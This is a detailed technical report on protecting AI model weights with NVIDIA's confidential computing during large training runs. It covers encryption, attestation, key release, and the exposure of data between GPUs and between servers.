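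Commands, like data, need protection from the host. Normally, a driver writes a list of commands into main memory and the GPU reads it from there, so a hostile host could read or edit the list. Gu and colleagues traced NVIDIA's solution in the driver that moves memory pages between the processor and the GPU. At start-up, this driver sends SEC2 a signed set of instructions, and SEC2 checks it and sets up 16 command channels inside the protected region. Each channel then repeatedly decrypts the next list of commands into protected memory and runs it from there.

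The host cannot read these lists, and any change it made to them would be detected, although some of SEC2's queue pointers and completion signals remain in plaintext. CUDA probably submits a training program's commands in a similar way, but Gu and colleagues could not confirm this.

NVIDIA designed CC mode so that existing programs run unchanged, and most do. The exceptions mainly use functions that give the GPU or another device direct access to memory that is now private. NVIDIA (2025) lists these functions in the release notes for its R580 drivers. They include GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card write straight into GPU memory and matters for training jobs that span many servers.

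### Counters against replay

A host could save the encrypted weights from one transfer and put them back in the staging buffer during a later one. The ciphertext and its authentication tag would both be genuine.

NVIDIA prevents the host from replaying or reordering messages by using a counter as the initialization vector (IV), the number AES-GCM requires for every message. Each channel has one counter for incoming data and one for outgoing data. The driver and the GPU keep their own copies of both counters and add one after every message. The receiver always uses its own counter, never a number supplied with the message. If the host replays message 41 when the copy engine has reached 57, the engine computes the tag with 57, the tags do not match, and the transfer fails. Reordered messages fail for the same reason. The host can still block messages, but that only stops the job.

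The counter also keeps the encryption secure. AES-GCM uses the key and the IV to generate a stream of random-looking bits, S, and combines it with the plaintext P by exclusive-or (⊕), which flips a bit of P wherever S has a one. The ciphertext is C = P ⊕ S. If two messages used the same key and IV, they would have the same S, and an eavesdropper could cancel it out:

C₁ ⊕ C₂ = (P₁ ⊕ S) ⊕ (P₂ ⊕ S) = P₁ ⊕ P₂

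Anyone who knew the first message could then read the second.

The IV is 96 bits long, and a counter that used all 96 bits would last more than two trillion years at a billion messages a second. But according to the release notes, transfers fail when the IVs run out, which suggests that only some of the bits count messages. The others may separate the channels, since all channels on one copy engine share a key and must never use the same IV.

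Replacing the key solves the problem and limits how much ciphertext an attacker can collect under one key. NVIDIA's software can do this automatically, but as of August 2025 it could not do so on Blackwell GPUs or in the Hopper mode that gives eight GPUs to one virtual machine. For the Hopper mode, NVIDIA advises users to restart the virtual machine, which creates new keys. A web service can restart its machines one at a time, but a training job would have to stop and resume from a checkpoint, which long runs do fairly often anyway.

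### Plaintext inside the package

Once the weights reach the protected region, the H100 stores them unencrypted in its high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips in the same sealed package as the processor. Leaving them unencrypted lets the arithmetic run at full speed.

The design relies on the package as a physical barrier. To read the memory directly, an attacker would have to open the package and probe very fine wiring, with a high chance of destroying the chip. NVIDIA excludes such sophisticated physical attacks from those CC mode is meant to stop. The RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card, has its memory chips outside the GPU's package, so in CC mode it encrypts the data it sends to them.

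### From Hopper to Blackwell

Within a single chip, the Blackwell generation keeps most of this design. The published driver code suggests that SEC2 can now start the GSP, a job that belonged to the FSP on Hopper. (Between chips the change is larger, because Blackwell can encrypt NVLink traffic.)

Blackwell was also meant to make the staging buffer unnecessary. Its hardware supports two standards that work together, TDISP and IDE. TDISP lets a confidential virtual machine check the GPU and then trust it to read and write the virtual machine's private memory directly. IDE encrypts traffic in the PCIe hardware, so the driver no longer has to encrypt each block in software and copy it to a shared buffer. That should be faster, and it leaves programmers fewer chances to forget to encrypt something. But a flaw in the GPU's firmware could expose more, because the GPU has direct access to the virtual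 machine's private memory.

The processor, the firmware, the operating system and any PCIe switch on the path must all support the new method, and that support has been slow to arrive. The August 2025 release still used a staging buffer on Blackwell, and Gu and colleagues found the same in the notes for the later 590 driver. Linux first supported PCIe link encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with version 6.19. A developer that rents Blackwell machines should therefore check which method they use rather than infer it from the chip.

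### What outsiders cannot inspect

NVIDIA has published the source code of its kernel drivers and attestation tools, but not that of the FSP, GSP and SEC2 firmware or the CUDA software that handles the weights. Nobody outside the company can fully trace how the GSP hands over to SEC2 during start-up, because the handover happens inside the chip.

Secure boot does not fill this gap, because a valid signature proves that the firmware came from NVIDIA but not that the code is free of flaws. The trusted computing base, meaning everything that must work correctly for the protection to hold, therefore includes NVIDIA's closed firmware and drivers along with the processor maker's security code. Gu and colleagues found unencrypted metadata in the parts they could examine and reported it to NVIDIA. The parts they could not examine probably contain similar mistakes.

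## How a machine proves itself and receives the keys

Before a developer sends a machine the key to encrypted checkpoints, attestation has to show that the machine has genuine GPUs in CC mode, a genuine confidential virtual machine, and the software the developer approved. The GPU and the CPU each sign a report on their own part of the machine, and the developer has to check both reports and the link between them.

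### Five certificates

A signing key comes in two halves. The private key makes signatures, and anyone with the public key can check them. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular owner.

The key that NVIDIA fuses into each GPU is called the device identity key, and the GPU does not sign its reports with it directly. At start-up, the GPU mixes a fused secret with hashes of some of its firmware to derive a second key pair, the attestation key. Changed firmware therefore leads to a different attestation key. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and NVIDIA's own certificates vouch for the identity key. Gu and colleagues extracted the full chain:

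| Certificate | Where the verifier gets it | Whose key signed it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | GPU | The GPU's identity key |
| Device identity | GPU | NVIDIA's provisioning authority |
| Provisioner | Driver | The authority for the GPU model |
| Model | Driver | NVIDIA's root authority |
| Root | The verifier's own copy | Itself |

The verifier is the program that checks the evidence, either inside the virtual machine or on a remote server. The driver also supplies a root certificate, but the verifier discards it because an attacker who controlled the driver could invent a root and sign a false certificate chain under it.

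The verifier also asks an NVIDIA server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates. This check matters more than usual because a GPU's certificates practically never expire. Intel (2026) published a sample result for two Blackwell GPUs in which the expiry date is December 31, 9999. If someone stole an identity key, revocation would be the only practical way to retire it.

### Sixty-four records

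The verifier next requests a report and sends a nonce, a random number used only once, which the GPU includes in the data it signs. The report has 64 records, each with the hash of one measured item, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block lists the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the card.

NVIDIA publishes the hashes it expects in files called Reference Integrity Manifests, one for the driver and one for the VBIOS. The verifier fetches the two files that match the version numbers in the report, checks NVIDIA's signatures on them, and compares their hashes with those in the report. If any hash differs, the GPU fails verification.

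An old firmware release still matches its own manifest, so a match does not show that the firmware is recent. Unless NVIDIA has revoked that manifest, the developer has to set a minimum version itself.

The word "driver" in these manifests is also misleading. In an NVIDIA forum thread, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user reported loading a modified kernel driver and still passing the check. The reply was that the measurements cover the firmware that the driver loads onto the GPU, and that NVIDIA's attestation does not check the kernel driver directly. The processor's report therefore has to cover the driver, because the driver negotiates the keys that protect the weights on their way to the GPU. The security firm CENSUS, which tested an H100 with Intel TDX on Google Cloud, warns in *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI*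 (2025) that a malicious driver could tamper with the key exchange.

### Tying the two reports together

With Intel TDX, the processor records a hash of the virtual machine's initial contents and adds more measurements as the machine boots. These can cover the driver if the kernel checks its disk against a measured hash. An Intel enclave outside the virtual machine then signs the measurements to produce a quote. The quote includes a 64-byte field that software in the virtual machine can fill with any data.

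If a developer checked the GPU report and the quote separately, a dishonest operator could start the approved virtual machine on a server whose GPU has CC mode off, then supply a GPU report from another server that is set up properly. Both signatures would be valid, so the developer would release the key, and the weights would end up in GPU memory that the operator can read. Approved software that refuses to use an unverified GPU would prevent this, but protecting the weights would then depend entirely on that local check.

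A better solution uses the 64-byte field. Software in the virtual machine collects the report from the GPU it is actually using and puts a hash of it in the field, so the processor's signature covers the GPU's report as well as its own. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes nesting the GPU report and details of the server in the quote this way, which also makes it harder for a hardware provider to copy the encrypted disk and boot it elsewhere. *C8s* (2026), a design for running software containers on confidential machines, also anchors trust in the processor and includes the GPU's evidence in a combined report.

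CENSUS had to build the link itself because Intel's combined service did not yet work on Google Cloud in April 2025. CENSUS's test server put a hash of its web certificate in the quote, and the client accepted GPU evidence only over a connection that used that certificate.

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are trying to standardize the attestation result. In *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*, Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues (2026) propose a field that records, as true, false or unknown, whether all the parts are provably bound to each other. They expect a developer to release secrets only if every part passes. Their May 2026 draft fits training poorly because it assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, but in a training job they share gradients or weights at every step.

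### Launching a training job

The published designs for releasing keys are mostly for finished models that run on a customer's machines. They include NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* and Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. The same steps should work for training, with the cloud operator in the customer's place.

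The developer encrypts the training text and a starting checkpoint and uploads both to the operator's storage. It gives the decryption key to a key broker, a service that releases the key only to machines that meet a written policy. The broker has to be out of the operator's reach, so the developer can run it on its own premises or, as Confidential AI does, inside a confidential virtual machine. The launch then goes as follows:

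1. The virtual machine starts, and a small program in it asks the broker for the key.
2. The broker replies with a fresh challenge, a nonce that it will accept only once.
3. The program creates a temporary key pair and collects GPU reports that include the challenge. It places a hash of the challenge, the GPU reports and the temporary public key in the processor's quote, and sends everything to the broker.
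4. The broker forwards the evidence to a verification service, which checks the signatures, revocations and measurements. In NVIDIA's design, this service can delegate the checks to NVIDIA and Intel.
5. The broker compares the verified results with the policy.
6. If they meet it, the broker encrypts the decryption key with the temporary public key and sends it.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the checkpoint and text in its private memory and passes them to the GPUs.

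The challenge stops the operator from reusing a report made before it altered the machine. The temporary key is needed because all these messages travel over the operator's network. Only the virtual machine has the private half, and the operator cannot substitute a key of its own because the processor has signed the hash of the real one.

A genuine report with valid signatures can still describe an unsafe setup. In TDX's debug mode, for example, the hypervisor can read the virtual machine's private memory. The quote records that debug mode is on, and the policy has to reject any such quote.

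The policy also has to identify the training program. Confidential AI explains that a launch measurement covers only what the virtual machine contains when it starts, and that its system starts containers later. Identical machines running different programs would therefore have the same launch measurement, and either program could fetch the other's keys. Confidential AI ties each key to a hash of the container and to the program's startup arguments. These arguments matter in training too, because one might turn off checkpoint encryption. Anyone at the developer who can edit the policy can authorize a different program to receive the keys.

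### Checkpoints and restarts

The key that encrypts new checkpoints inside the virtual machine must remain available after the server that wrote them is gone. CENSUS compares two ways to manage storage keys. With a broker, the developer can refuse access later, but a machine that cannot reach the broker cannot read its disk. Alternatively, the virtual machine can create a key and seal it to its own measured state. This needs no outside service, but nobody can revoke the key, and only the same virtual machine can recover it.

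Sealed keys are a poor choice for training because, if a server fails, its replacement cannot read its checkpoints. A broker avoids this problem because it can give the same key to any server that passes the checks.

Suppose one server in a large job fails. The job stops, and the scheduler brings in a spare, which has no keys. The spare boots the approved virtual machine, answers a new attestation challenge, receives the checkpoint key and loads its share of the last checkpoint. Servers whose virtual machines kept running still have the key in memory and can reload at once, but any server that rebooted has to attest again.

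Authenticated encryption would let the training software detect a checkpoint that the operator had altered, but not an old one returned in place of the latest. For example, the operator could return Monday's checkpoint on Thursday, and its authentication tags would still be valid. This would waste computing time without exposing the weights. The training software could detect the substitution by storing the latest checkpoint's number with the broker.

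If interruptions were as frequent as in Meta's Llama 3 run, which had more than eight a day, a broker failure would soon stop the whole job. The verification services also have to stay up. Intel's combined service normally relies on NVIDIA's, and Intel warns that the nonce can expire during a long delay there, so it recommends that clients retry. Intel also offers a local verifier for the GPU reports, which still needs NVIDIA's reference values and revocation data.

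### Thousands of machines with changing firmware

A cluster of 2,000 servers with eight GPUs each would produce 16,000 GPU reports, with just over a million measurement records in total. Intel's service accepts at most eight GPUs per request, so a full launch would take at least 2,000 requests. Computers can easily handle this volume, but deciding which measurements to accept is harder because the measurements change with each update.

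The minimum VBIOS version for NVIDIA's R580 drivers depends on the GPU. The release notes list one minimum for the H100 and H200, another for the H20 and a third for the H800. They also list minimum versions of the host's kernel and the verifier. Even a correct machine can fail attestation. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists a known issue in which GPU attestation may report a mismatch in record 9, and the workaround includes fully stopping the machine. When CENSUS tried a newer driver than the deployment guide specified, the virtual machine's kernel crashed.

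An operator that updates its servers in batches will have two firmware versions in use for a while. If the policy accepts only the old version, updated spares cannot join the job. If it accepts both indefinitely, the operator can keep running the old one after someone finds a flaw in it. The developer probably has to approve each new version before the operator installs it, accept both for a fixed period, and then stop accepting the old one.

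Attestation also describes a machine only at the moment of the check. Kostal and colleagues assume that the hardware stays the same afterwards and want systems to block any GPU added later. An NVIDIA article about inference describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Repeated checks make more sense for a run that lasts months, and a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *Broken GPU state query failure in AMD + H100* recommends occasionally attesting the GPU again from inside the virtual machine. If a later check fails, the developer can stop the job and the broker can refuse the next restart, but neither can take back a key the machine already has.

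### Who has to be trusted

Verifying the GPU depends almost entirely on NVIDIA. The company makes the chip, certifies its key, and runs three online services for reference values, revocation status and remote verification. A developer with its own verifier doesn't need the remote verification service, but it still relies on NVIDIA to report reference values and revocation status truthfully.

Intel has comparable power over the processor's report. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies a processor's attestation key, and so could re-sign an altered quote without breaking the certificate chain. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but the developer has no technical defense against it.

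Developers also cannot check some reference values independently. CENSUS reproduced part of the boot measurements from a public Ubuntu image. It could not reproduce the measurement of the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates the virtual machines, because Intel had released no tools for rebuilding it. Google had also not published the source code of the virtual machine's start-up firmware. In both cases, the developer can only compare the measured hash with a value from the company that wrote the code.

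Whoever runs the verification service can approve a bad machine. Intel's service returns a signed token with its findings, and a developer that reads only the verdict is trusting the service instead of the hardware. CENSUS found an apparently innocent bug in Intel's service during its tests, and advises customers to compare the token with the original quote. An operator's own verification service is a weak choice because the operator is the party under suspicion.

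### OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest

In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published an open standard for releasing weights under conditions set by their developer. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the standard, called the Weight Custody Manifest, as a preview for programmers with a specification, a Python toolkit and a public test suite. It is mainly for companies that deliver finished models to customers' machines. The exchange closely resembles the launch above, with a single-use challenge, a temporary transport key and a broker that checks certificates, revocation and freshness. It includes GPU attestation only where the developer's conditions require it.

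There is little public evidence that the protocol works. All 91 cases in the test suite use synthetic evidence, and the suite skips cryptographic verification of the GPU. The public demonstration runs the broker and the protected program in one ordinary Python process with a placeholder key. Passing the tests shows that the protocol's logic behaves as written, which is useful to other programmers but reveals little about real hardware. OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an H100 and on separate AMD and Intel confidential servers. A developer would have to repeat that on the machines it plans to rent.

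A verifier following the standard also cannot distinguish a chip's own signature from one made with a key that an attacker has extracted from the chip. Every scheme in this section has this weakness, because a forged report signed with a genuine key passes all the checks.

### Signature algorithms and their replacement

The H100's identity key and Intel's attestation key are both elliptic-curve keys. NVIDIA (2025) specifies the hash function SHA-384 and the elliptic curve P-384 for attesting its network devices, though its GPUs may use a different hash function or curve. A large enough quantum computer could calculate an elliptic-curve private key from the public key, which would let the computer's operator forge attestation reports.

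OPAQUE is working with the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates to keep signed evidence about AI agents verifiable even if attackers have quantum computers, according to Enterprise AI World's *OPAQUE Unveils OPAQUE 3.0 Delivering an Agent Governance Toolkit with Verifiable Identity*. *Agent Manifest SDK*, a sister specification to the Weight Custody Manifest, uses the elliptic-curve scheme Ed25519 by default. It also offers ML-DSA-65, a US post-quantum standard, and a mode that requires both signatures, so that a forger would have to break both schemes.

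These plans do not change the signatures the chips make. An update can change the algorithms that software uses, but not a key fused into silicon, so replacing the identity keys would probably require new chips.

The encryption that delivers the key may need replacing sooner than the signatures. A forged report is useful only while a broker still accepts it, but an operator could record the broker's message today and keep a copy of the encrypted checkpoint. If the temporary key pair uses elliptic curves, the operator could use a future quantum computer to recover the decryption key from the message and decrypt the checkpoint, and the developer could no longer prevent it.

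## Extending the protection across many GPUs and many servers

During pre-training, GPUs constantly send parts of the model to each other, so those parts must be hidden in transit as well as in each GPU's memory. Even a fairly small model fills a server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports tests on a server with eight B200 GPUs, each with 183 GB of usable memory, for a total of just under 1.5 TB. At 16 bytes per parameter, that could hold the weights, gradients and optimizer state of a 90-billion-parameter model, with almost no room for activations. One copy of Kimi K2, which has more than a trillion parameters, took up 32 servers.

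The protection therefore has to cover both NVLink and the network between servers.

### What each kind of parallelism sends

Developers divide the work among GPUs in four main ways, and large runs usually combine several of them.

| Method | What each GPU holds | What it sends |
|---|---|---|
| Data parallelism | The same weights as its counterparts, but different text | Gradients, and often updated weights |
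| Tensor parallelism | A slice of every layer | Partial results, which the GPUs add up at each layer |
| Pipeline parallelism | A few consecutive layers | Activations to the next GPU, and their gradients back |
| Expert parallelism | Some of the model's experts | Activations to the chosen experts, and their results back |

Experts are alternative sub-networks within a layer, and the model uses a few of them for each token. Kimi K2 Thinking, a later version of Kimi K2, has 384 experts and uses eight at a time, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026).

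Data parallelism exposes the weights most directly when GPUs divide the optimizer state, because they then send each other updated weights at every step. If they pass these weights around a ring, each GPU forwards every piece except the one its neighbor already has, so a tap on one link in a ring of 32 GPUs would catch 31 of the 32 pieces. Each ring covers only the part of the model that its GPUs hold, so copying a model the size of Kimi K2 could take hundreds of cable taps, although an operator who controls the network switches does not need any.

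If the GPUs exchange only gradients, the eavesdropper has to calculate the weights. The optimizer follows fixed rules, so an eavesdropper who had one stolen checkpoint, knew the settings, and recorded the summed gradients at every later step could repeat the optimizer's arithmetic. This would reproduce the weights for the rest of the run, apart from small rounding errors.

The other three methods send the inputs and outputs of parts of the model, rather than the weights. Suppose one part only multiplied its input x by a matrix of weights W, giving y = Wx. An eavesdropper who recorded as many independent inputs as x has entries, along with their outputs, could solve for W exactly. Real layers also apply nonlinear functions, so the eavesdropper would instead have to train a copy of each part on the recorded pairs. One training step in the Kimi K2 run processed 67 million tokens with the weights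 held fixed, so a single step could provide many such pairs.

That attack is theoretically possible but would take far more work than copying weights. It should be easiest with expert parallelism, where the traffic isolates one small sub-network, and hardest with pipeline parallelism, where several layers separate the input from the output. Activations near the start of the model would probably also reveal the training text.

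Tensor parallelism needs an exchange at every layer, so developers usually keep it on NVLink. Data parallelism can tolerate slower links, so its traffic often runs between servers over the operator's network, which CC mode doesn't encrypt. This traffic also exposes the weights most directly.

### How far the protected area reaches

| Hardware | Largest protected group | NVLink encrypted | Main public evidence |
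|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, standard CC mode | 1 GPU | Not used | Security analysis by Gu and colleagues |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe mode | 8 GPUs | No | NVIDIA's documents |
| Blackwell server | 8 GPUs | Yes | Speed tests by Asad and Grunseid |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 72 GPUs | Yes, according to NVIDIA | NVIDIA's announcements |

On Hopper, the standard mode gives each confidential virtual machine one GPU and doesn't support direct transfers between GPUs. NVIDIA has added support for running several such machines on one server, according to its August 2025 release notes. These machines could work on the same training job, but all traffic between their GPUs would have to pass through the CPU.

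The alternative is Protected PCIe, which assigns eight GPUs and the four NVLink switches that connect them to a single confidential virtual machine. It works only on air-cooled servers with exactly that layout. Attestation covers the switches as well as the GPUs, according to NVIDIA's announcement of the mode. Protected PCIe encrypts traffic between the processor and the GPUs, but Nertney and Mandakolathur confirm that it does not encrypt traffic between the GPUs.

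Gu and colleagues explain why encrypting the data sent between GPUs would be awkward on Hopper. Each pair of GPUs would need its own keys, and an eight-GPU server has 28 pairs. The sender would have to encrypt the data and write it to a small unprotected area of GPU memory. The receiver would then copy it from there and decrypt it into its own protected region. NVIDIA left out the encryption for speed.

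The operator's software should still be unable to read NVLink traffic in this mode, because the switches belong to the protected virtual machine. A physical tap could read it, as an NVIDIA forum reply confirms in *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*. The reply adds that decoding equipment may be hard to get because NVLink is proprietary, and that an attacker would probably have to modify the circuit board. A tap might also disturb the signal enough for the customer to notice. These obstacles would probably stop an opportunistic technician, but they offer much less assurance against a state that can build its own equipment.

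Blackwell puts encryption hardware in NVLink. Nertney and Mandakolathur described an encrypted eight-GPU mode in August 2025, but according to the release notes from the same month, Blackwell was still limited to one GPU per confidential virtual machine. In another forum thread, *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user reported that NVLink did not appear in a virtual machine with eight GPUs. NVIDIA replied that support would come in a later release, and the user eventually got eight B200s working with encrypted NVLink on the 590 driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA listed the feature for B200 and B300 servers.

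Asad and Grunseid, of the confidential computing company Confidential.ai, provide the best outside evidence that the eight-GPU mode works for training. They trained two models of roughly 40 billion parameters with encrypted NVLink and lost 10 to 13 percent in speed in the better configurations. They measured performance and assumed the mode was secure, so their results don't show that an attacker would fail to read the traffic.

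Developers should also ask whether the NVLink switches hold any of the keys. If they do, the switches can read the traffic, and their firmware belongs to the trusted computing base.

The eight-GPU mode is fairly rigid. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for its confidential-container software require every GPU on the server to use CC mode, and a multi-GPU job must assign them all to one virtual machine. CC mode also blocks multicast, which lets an NVLink switch deliver data from one GPU to several others at once, so training software that relies on multicast needs another method. Encryption can't be the only reason multicast is unavailable, because Hopper's unencrypted eight-GPU mode also lacks it.

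### A whole rack as one enclave

Vera Rubin NVL72, the successor to NVIDIA's Blackwell racks, connects 72 Rubin GPUs and 36 Vera processors through NVLink. NVIDIA describes the GPUs, processors and connections as a single security domain, and StorageReview calls the rack the first rack-scale system with NVIDIA's confidential computing throughout. If so, the earlier GB300 rack, which also has 72 GPUs, lacks confidential computing across the whole rack, and a Blackwell rack may not offer the same protection as a Blackwell server.

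A larger enclave helps training because tensor parallelism and expert parallelism can spread over 72 GPUs without leaving encrypted NVLink, so fewer groups have to communicate over the ordinary network. A job with 10,000 GPUs would still need 139 racks.

The design also changes whom the developer has to trust. Vera is an Arm processor, so the rack can't use Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. Instead, NVIDIA supplies the protection for both the processor and the GPU, so a serious flaw in its security design could affect both.

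StorageReview reports that technicians can remove NVLink switch trays while the rack keeps running. This helps during a long training run, but it also gives a bribed technician a routine reason to handle the links during a job. Encryption would stop the technician from reading the traffic with a simple tap. If the switches hold keys, the system would also need to attest each replacement tray before letting it join.

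NVIDIA announced the rack-wide protection in January 2026, and CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) listed it among the new features. In June, Techzine's *Nvidia's plans for Vera Rubin, DGX Station, agents and robots* (2026) reported that production was increasing and manufacturers were preparing systems for customers in the fall. In July, Roach's *Behind the scenes at Nvidia's Engineering SuperLab* (2026) described a rack running OpenAI workloads in NVIDIA's own laboratory.

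These reports are good evidence that the hardware works, but not that anyone has trained a model with the rack-wide enclave switched on. As of early December 2026, no outside test of the rack-wide enclave appears to be public, and the largest protected group with public outside test results for training is eight GPUs.

### The detour between servers

Clusters normally move data between servers with GPUDirect RDMA (remote direct memory access). A network card in one server reads directly from GPU memory, and a card in the other server writes directly into the receiving GPU's memory. The CPUs set up the transfer but don't handle the data.

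CC mode blocks this because the network card is outside the enclave. A card that could read a GPU's protected memory could hand the weights to the operator. Asad and Grunseid reported that CC mode still blocked GPUDirect RDMA in June 2026. The data has to go through both processors instead:

1. The first GPU encrypts the data and puts it in a staging buffer in main memory.
2. The confidential virtual machine decrypts the data in its private memory, then encrypts it again for the network.
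3. The network cards carry the ciphertext to the other server.
4. The second virtual machine decrypts the data and encrypts it again for its own GPU.
5. The second GPU fetches the data from another staging buffer and decrypts it.

The training software has to provide the network encryption in steps 2 to 4, because CC mode protects data only between the GPU and the virtual machine. Gu and colleagues describe software encryption, such as TLS, as the usual way to protect network traffic leaving a confidential virtual machine. NVIDIA excludes network security outside the enclave from its confidential-container design. A developer could therefore turn on CC mode everywhere, pass every attestation check and still send the weights unencrypted across the operator's switches.

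Encryption also isn't enough if the server receiving the data is untrustworthy. An operator could replace a failed server with an ordinary, unprotected one. If the other servers accepted it, they would send it the weights as part of normal training. Servers therefore have to authenticate each other. One solution is for the key broker to release the network keys only to servers that pass attestation, as it does with the checkpoint key.

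The slowest part of the detour is probably the connection between each GPU and its processor. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB/s on this path because NVIDIA's software encrypts the traffic for each GPU on a single processor core. Adding threads didn't help, and with 16 threads the speed toward the GPU fell to 5.4 GB/s. A server with eight GPUs has eight separate sessions, so it might reach 80 GB/s in total. That is a fifth of the 400 GB/s that the eight 400-gigabit network connections in one of Kimi K2's servers can carry.

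Encrypting the data again for the network should be less of a problem. One core in the test server could encrypt about 13.9 GB/s, so six cores could handle 80 GB/s in one direction.

### An estimate for a 41-billion-parameter model

Asad and Grunseid tested only one server, so they did not measure traffic between servers, and the following figures are estimates. Suppose several servers train a 41-billion-parameter model with data parallelism. Each server has a full copy of the model split across eight GPUs, and each GPU combines its gradients with those of its counterparts in the other servers.

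| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters per GPU | 41 billion ÷ 8 | About 5 billion |
| Gradients per GPU | 5 billion × 2 bytes | About 10 GB |
| Data each GPU sends per all-reduce | Nearly 2 × 10 GB | About 20 GB |
| Time with a direct 400-gigabit connection | 20 GB ÷ 50 GB/s | 0.4 seconds |
| Time on the encrypted host path | 20 GB ÷ 10 GB/s | 2 to 4 seconds |

The last row is a range because each GPU also receives about 20 GB. The exchange takes 2 seconds if sending and receiving can both run at full speed at once, and 4 seconds if they have to share one core's capacity.

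For comparison, one training step of a 41-billion-parameter model took Asad and Grunseid about 14 seconds on a single server with CC mode off. An extra 1.6 to 3.6 seconds would be a considerable delay. The software could hide some of it by sending gradients while the backward pass is still running. The developer could also process more text between exchanges, as far as training allows.

The estimate could be too low because it leaves out network encryption and time spent waiting for slower servers. In another of Asad and Grunseid's measurements, data moved to the GPU at only 3.5 GB/s. At that rate, receiving 20 GB would take almost 6 seconds.

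The amount of data per GPU doesn't necessarily grow with the model, because larger models use more GPUs. Kimi K2's 1.04 trillion parameters, divided over 256 GPUs, come to about 4 billion each. But servers training a model of that size also have to exchange activations, not just the gradients counted in this estimate. Expert parallelism is likely to slow down the most, because it exchanges activations at every layer that contains experts, and the next layer can't start until the results arrive, so developers have a strong reason to keep that traffic on NVLink.

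### Trusted I/O

Trusted I/O, which relies on the TDISP and IDE standards, would remove the detour by letting devices join the enclave. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO.

In the process Gu and colleagues describe, the operator's host assigns a device to a virtual machine and starts the attestation. A security manager on the processor's side checks the device's identity and firmware, then passes the evidence to the virtual machine, which makes the final decision on whether to accept the device. Once accepted, the device can access the virtual machine's private memory directly, and the processor's memory-access controls limit it to that virtual machine.

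If the virtual machine accepted only the GPU, only the GPU's connection to the processor would speed up. The virtual machine would also have to accept the network card to restore GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid expect direct transfers to become possible on platforms that support TDISP for both devices.

Trusting the network cards would enlarge the trusted computing base. Today, a malicious network card in a confidential server can't expose properly encrypted data. A trusted card would handle weights in plaintext, so a flaw in its firmware could leak them. The developer would need to attest eight network cards per server as well as the GPUs, and track the cards' firmware versions.

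Alternatively, the GPU could encrypt the data for its counterpart in the other server. The network cards would then carry only ciphertext and could stay outside the enclave. This would extend the method that Gu and colleagues describe for transfers between GPUs in one server. But CC mode currently blocks GPUDirect RDMA altogether, so it doesn't allow this either.

Linux developers added the first of the necessary support in February 2026 and planned to add more in later versions. In June, Asad and Grunseid wrote that the hardware and driver support was not yet shipping for their combination of a recent Intel processor, B200 GPUs and a 595-series driver. No public test since then appears to show GPUDirect RDMA working between servers in CC mode, so a developer planning a run in late 2026 should allow for the detour.

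### Encryption in the network card

TDISP and IDE protect data only as far as the network card. The card would still have to encrypt the data before sending it over the operator's cables. Many data-center network cards can already do this in hardware, so the processor would not have to.

The protection depends on which machines can decrypt the traffic between servers. MACsec, a common standard, encrypts each link separately, so an ordinary switch decrypts the data and encrypts it again for the next link. This protects the data from someone who taps a cable, but not from an operator who controls the switch. IPsec can encrypt traffic from one server to another, so that the switches in between receive only ciphertext and the addresses they need for delivery.

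Even IPsec doesn't help if the operator's software gives the card its keys. A confidential virtual machine would have to attest the card and install the keys itself. BlueField-4, the separate processor that handles networking and security in Vera Rubin systems, may have the same problem. StorageReview describes its security system as a single control point for provisioning and isolating large AI installations. If the operator runs that control point, encryption on BlueField-4 protects customers from each other but not from the operator.

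Routing data through the processor should be faster on Vera Rubin, because the connection between its processors and GPUs is much faster than PCIe. But the protection StorageReview describes covers the processors, GPUs and NVLink, and NVLink ends at the edge of the rack. Ordinary network cards and Ethernet switches carry the traffic between racks. Until NVIDIA documents an encrypted path for that traffic, the developer has to provide one.

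Dedicated servers make encryption keys simpler to manage. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal on October 21, 2026, for frontier developers that use dedicated servers at outside cloud companies. The developer controls the host's software, so it could install the network card's keys without involving the operator. The operator would still own the switches, so traffic between servers would need end-to-end encryption. A developer would also need to find out whether the service allows GPUDirect RDMA, because this could decide whether a large training run is practical.

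## What the protection costs in training time

Two studies provide most of the public evidence on how much enclaves slow down training on several GPUs, and their results differ widely. In *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), Lee, Wang and colleagues found that training on four GPUs took 8.68 times as long on average with the protection on, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Asad and Grunseid found that training on eight Blackwell GPUs took only 11 to 24 percent longer.

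| | Lee and colleagues | Asad and Grunseid |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption between GPUs | The researchers' own code, running on the GPUs | Hardware in NVLink |
| Largest model | 1.5 billion parameters | About 43 billion parameters |
| How the GPUs share the work | Data parallelism | Tensor or expert parallelism |
| Work per step | One example per GPU for the GPT-2 models | Roughly 280,000 tokens for the 41-billion-parameter model |

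The 280,000 tokens are an estimate from the reported computing speed, using the common rule of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token.

### Counting the encryptions in one step

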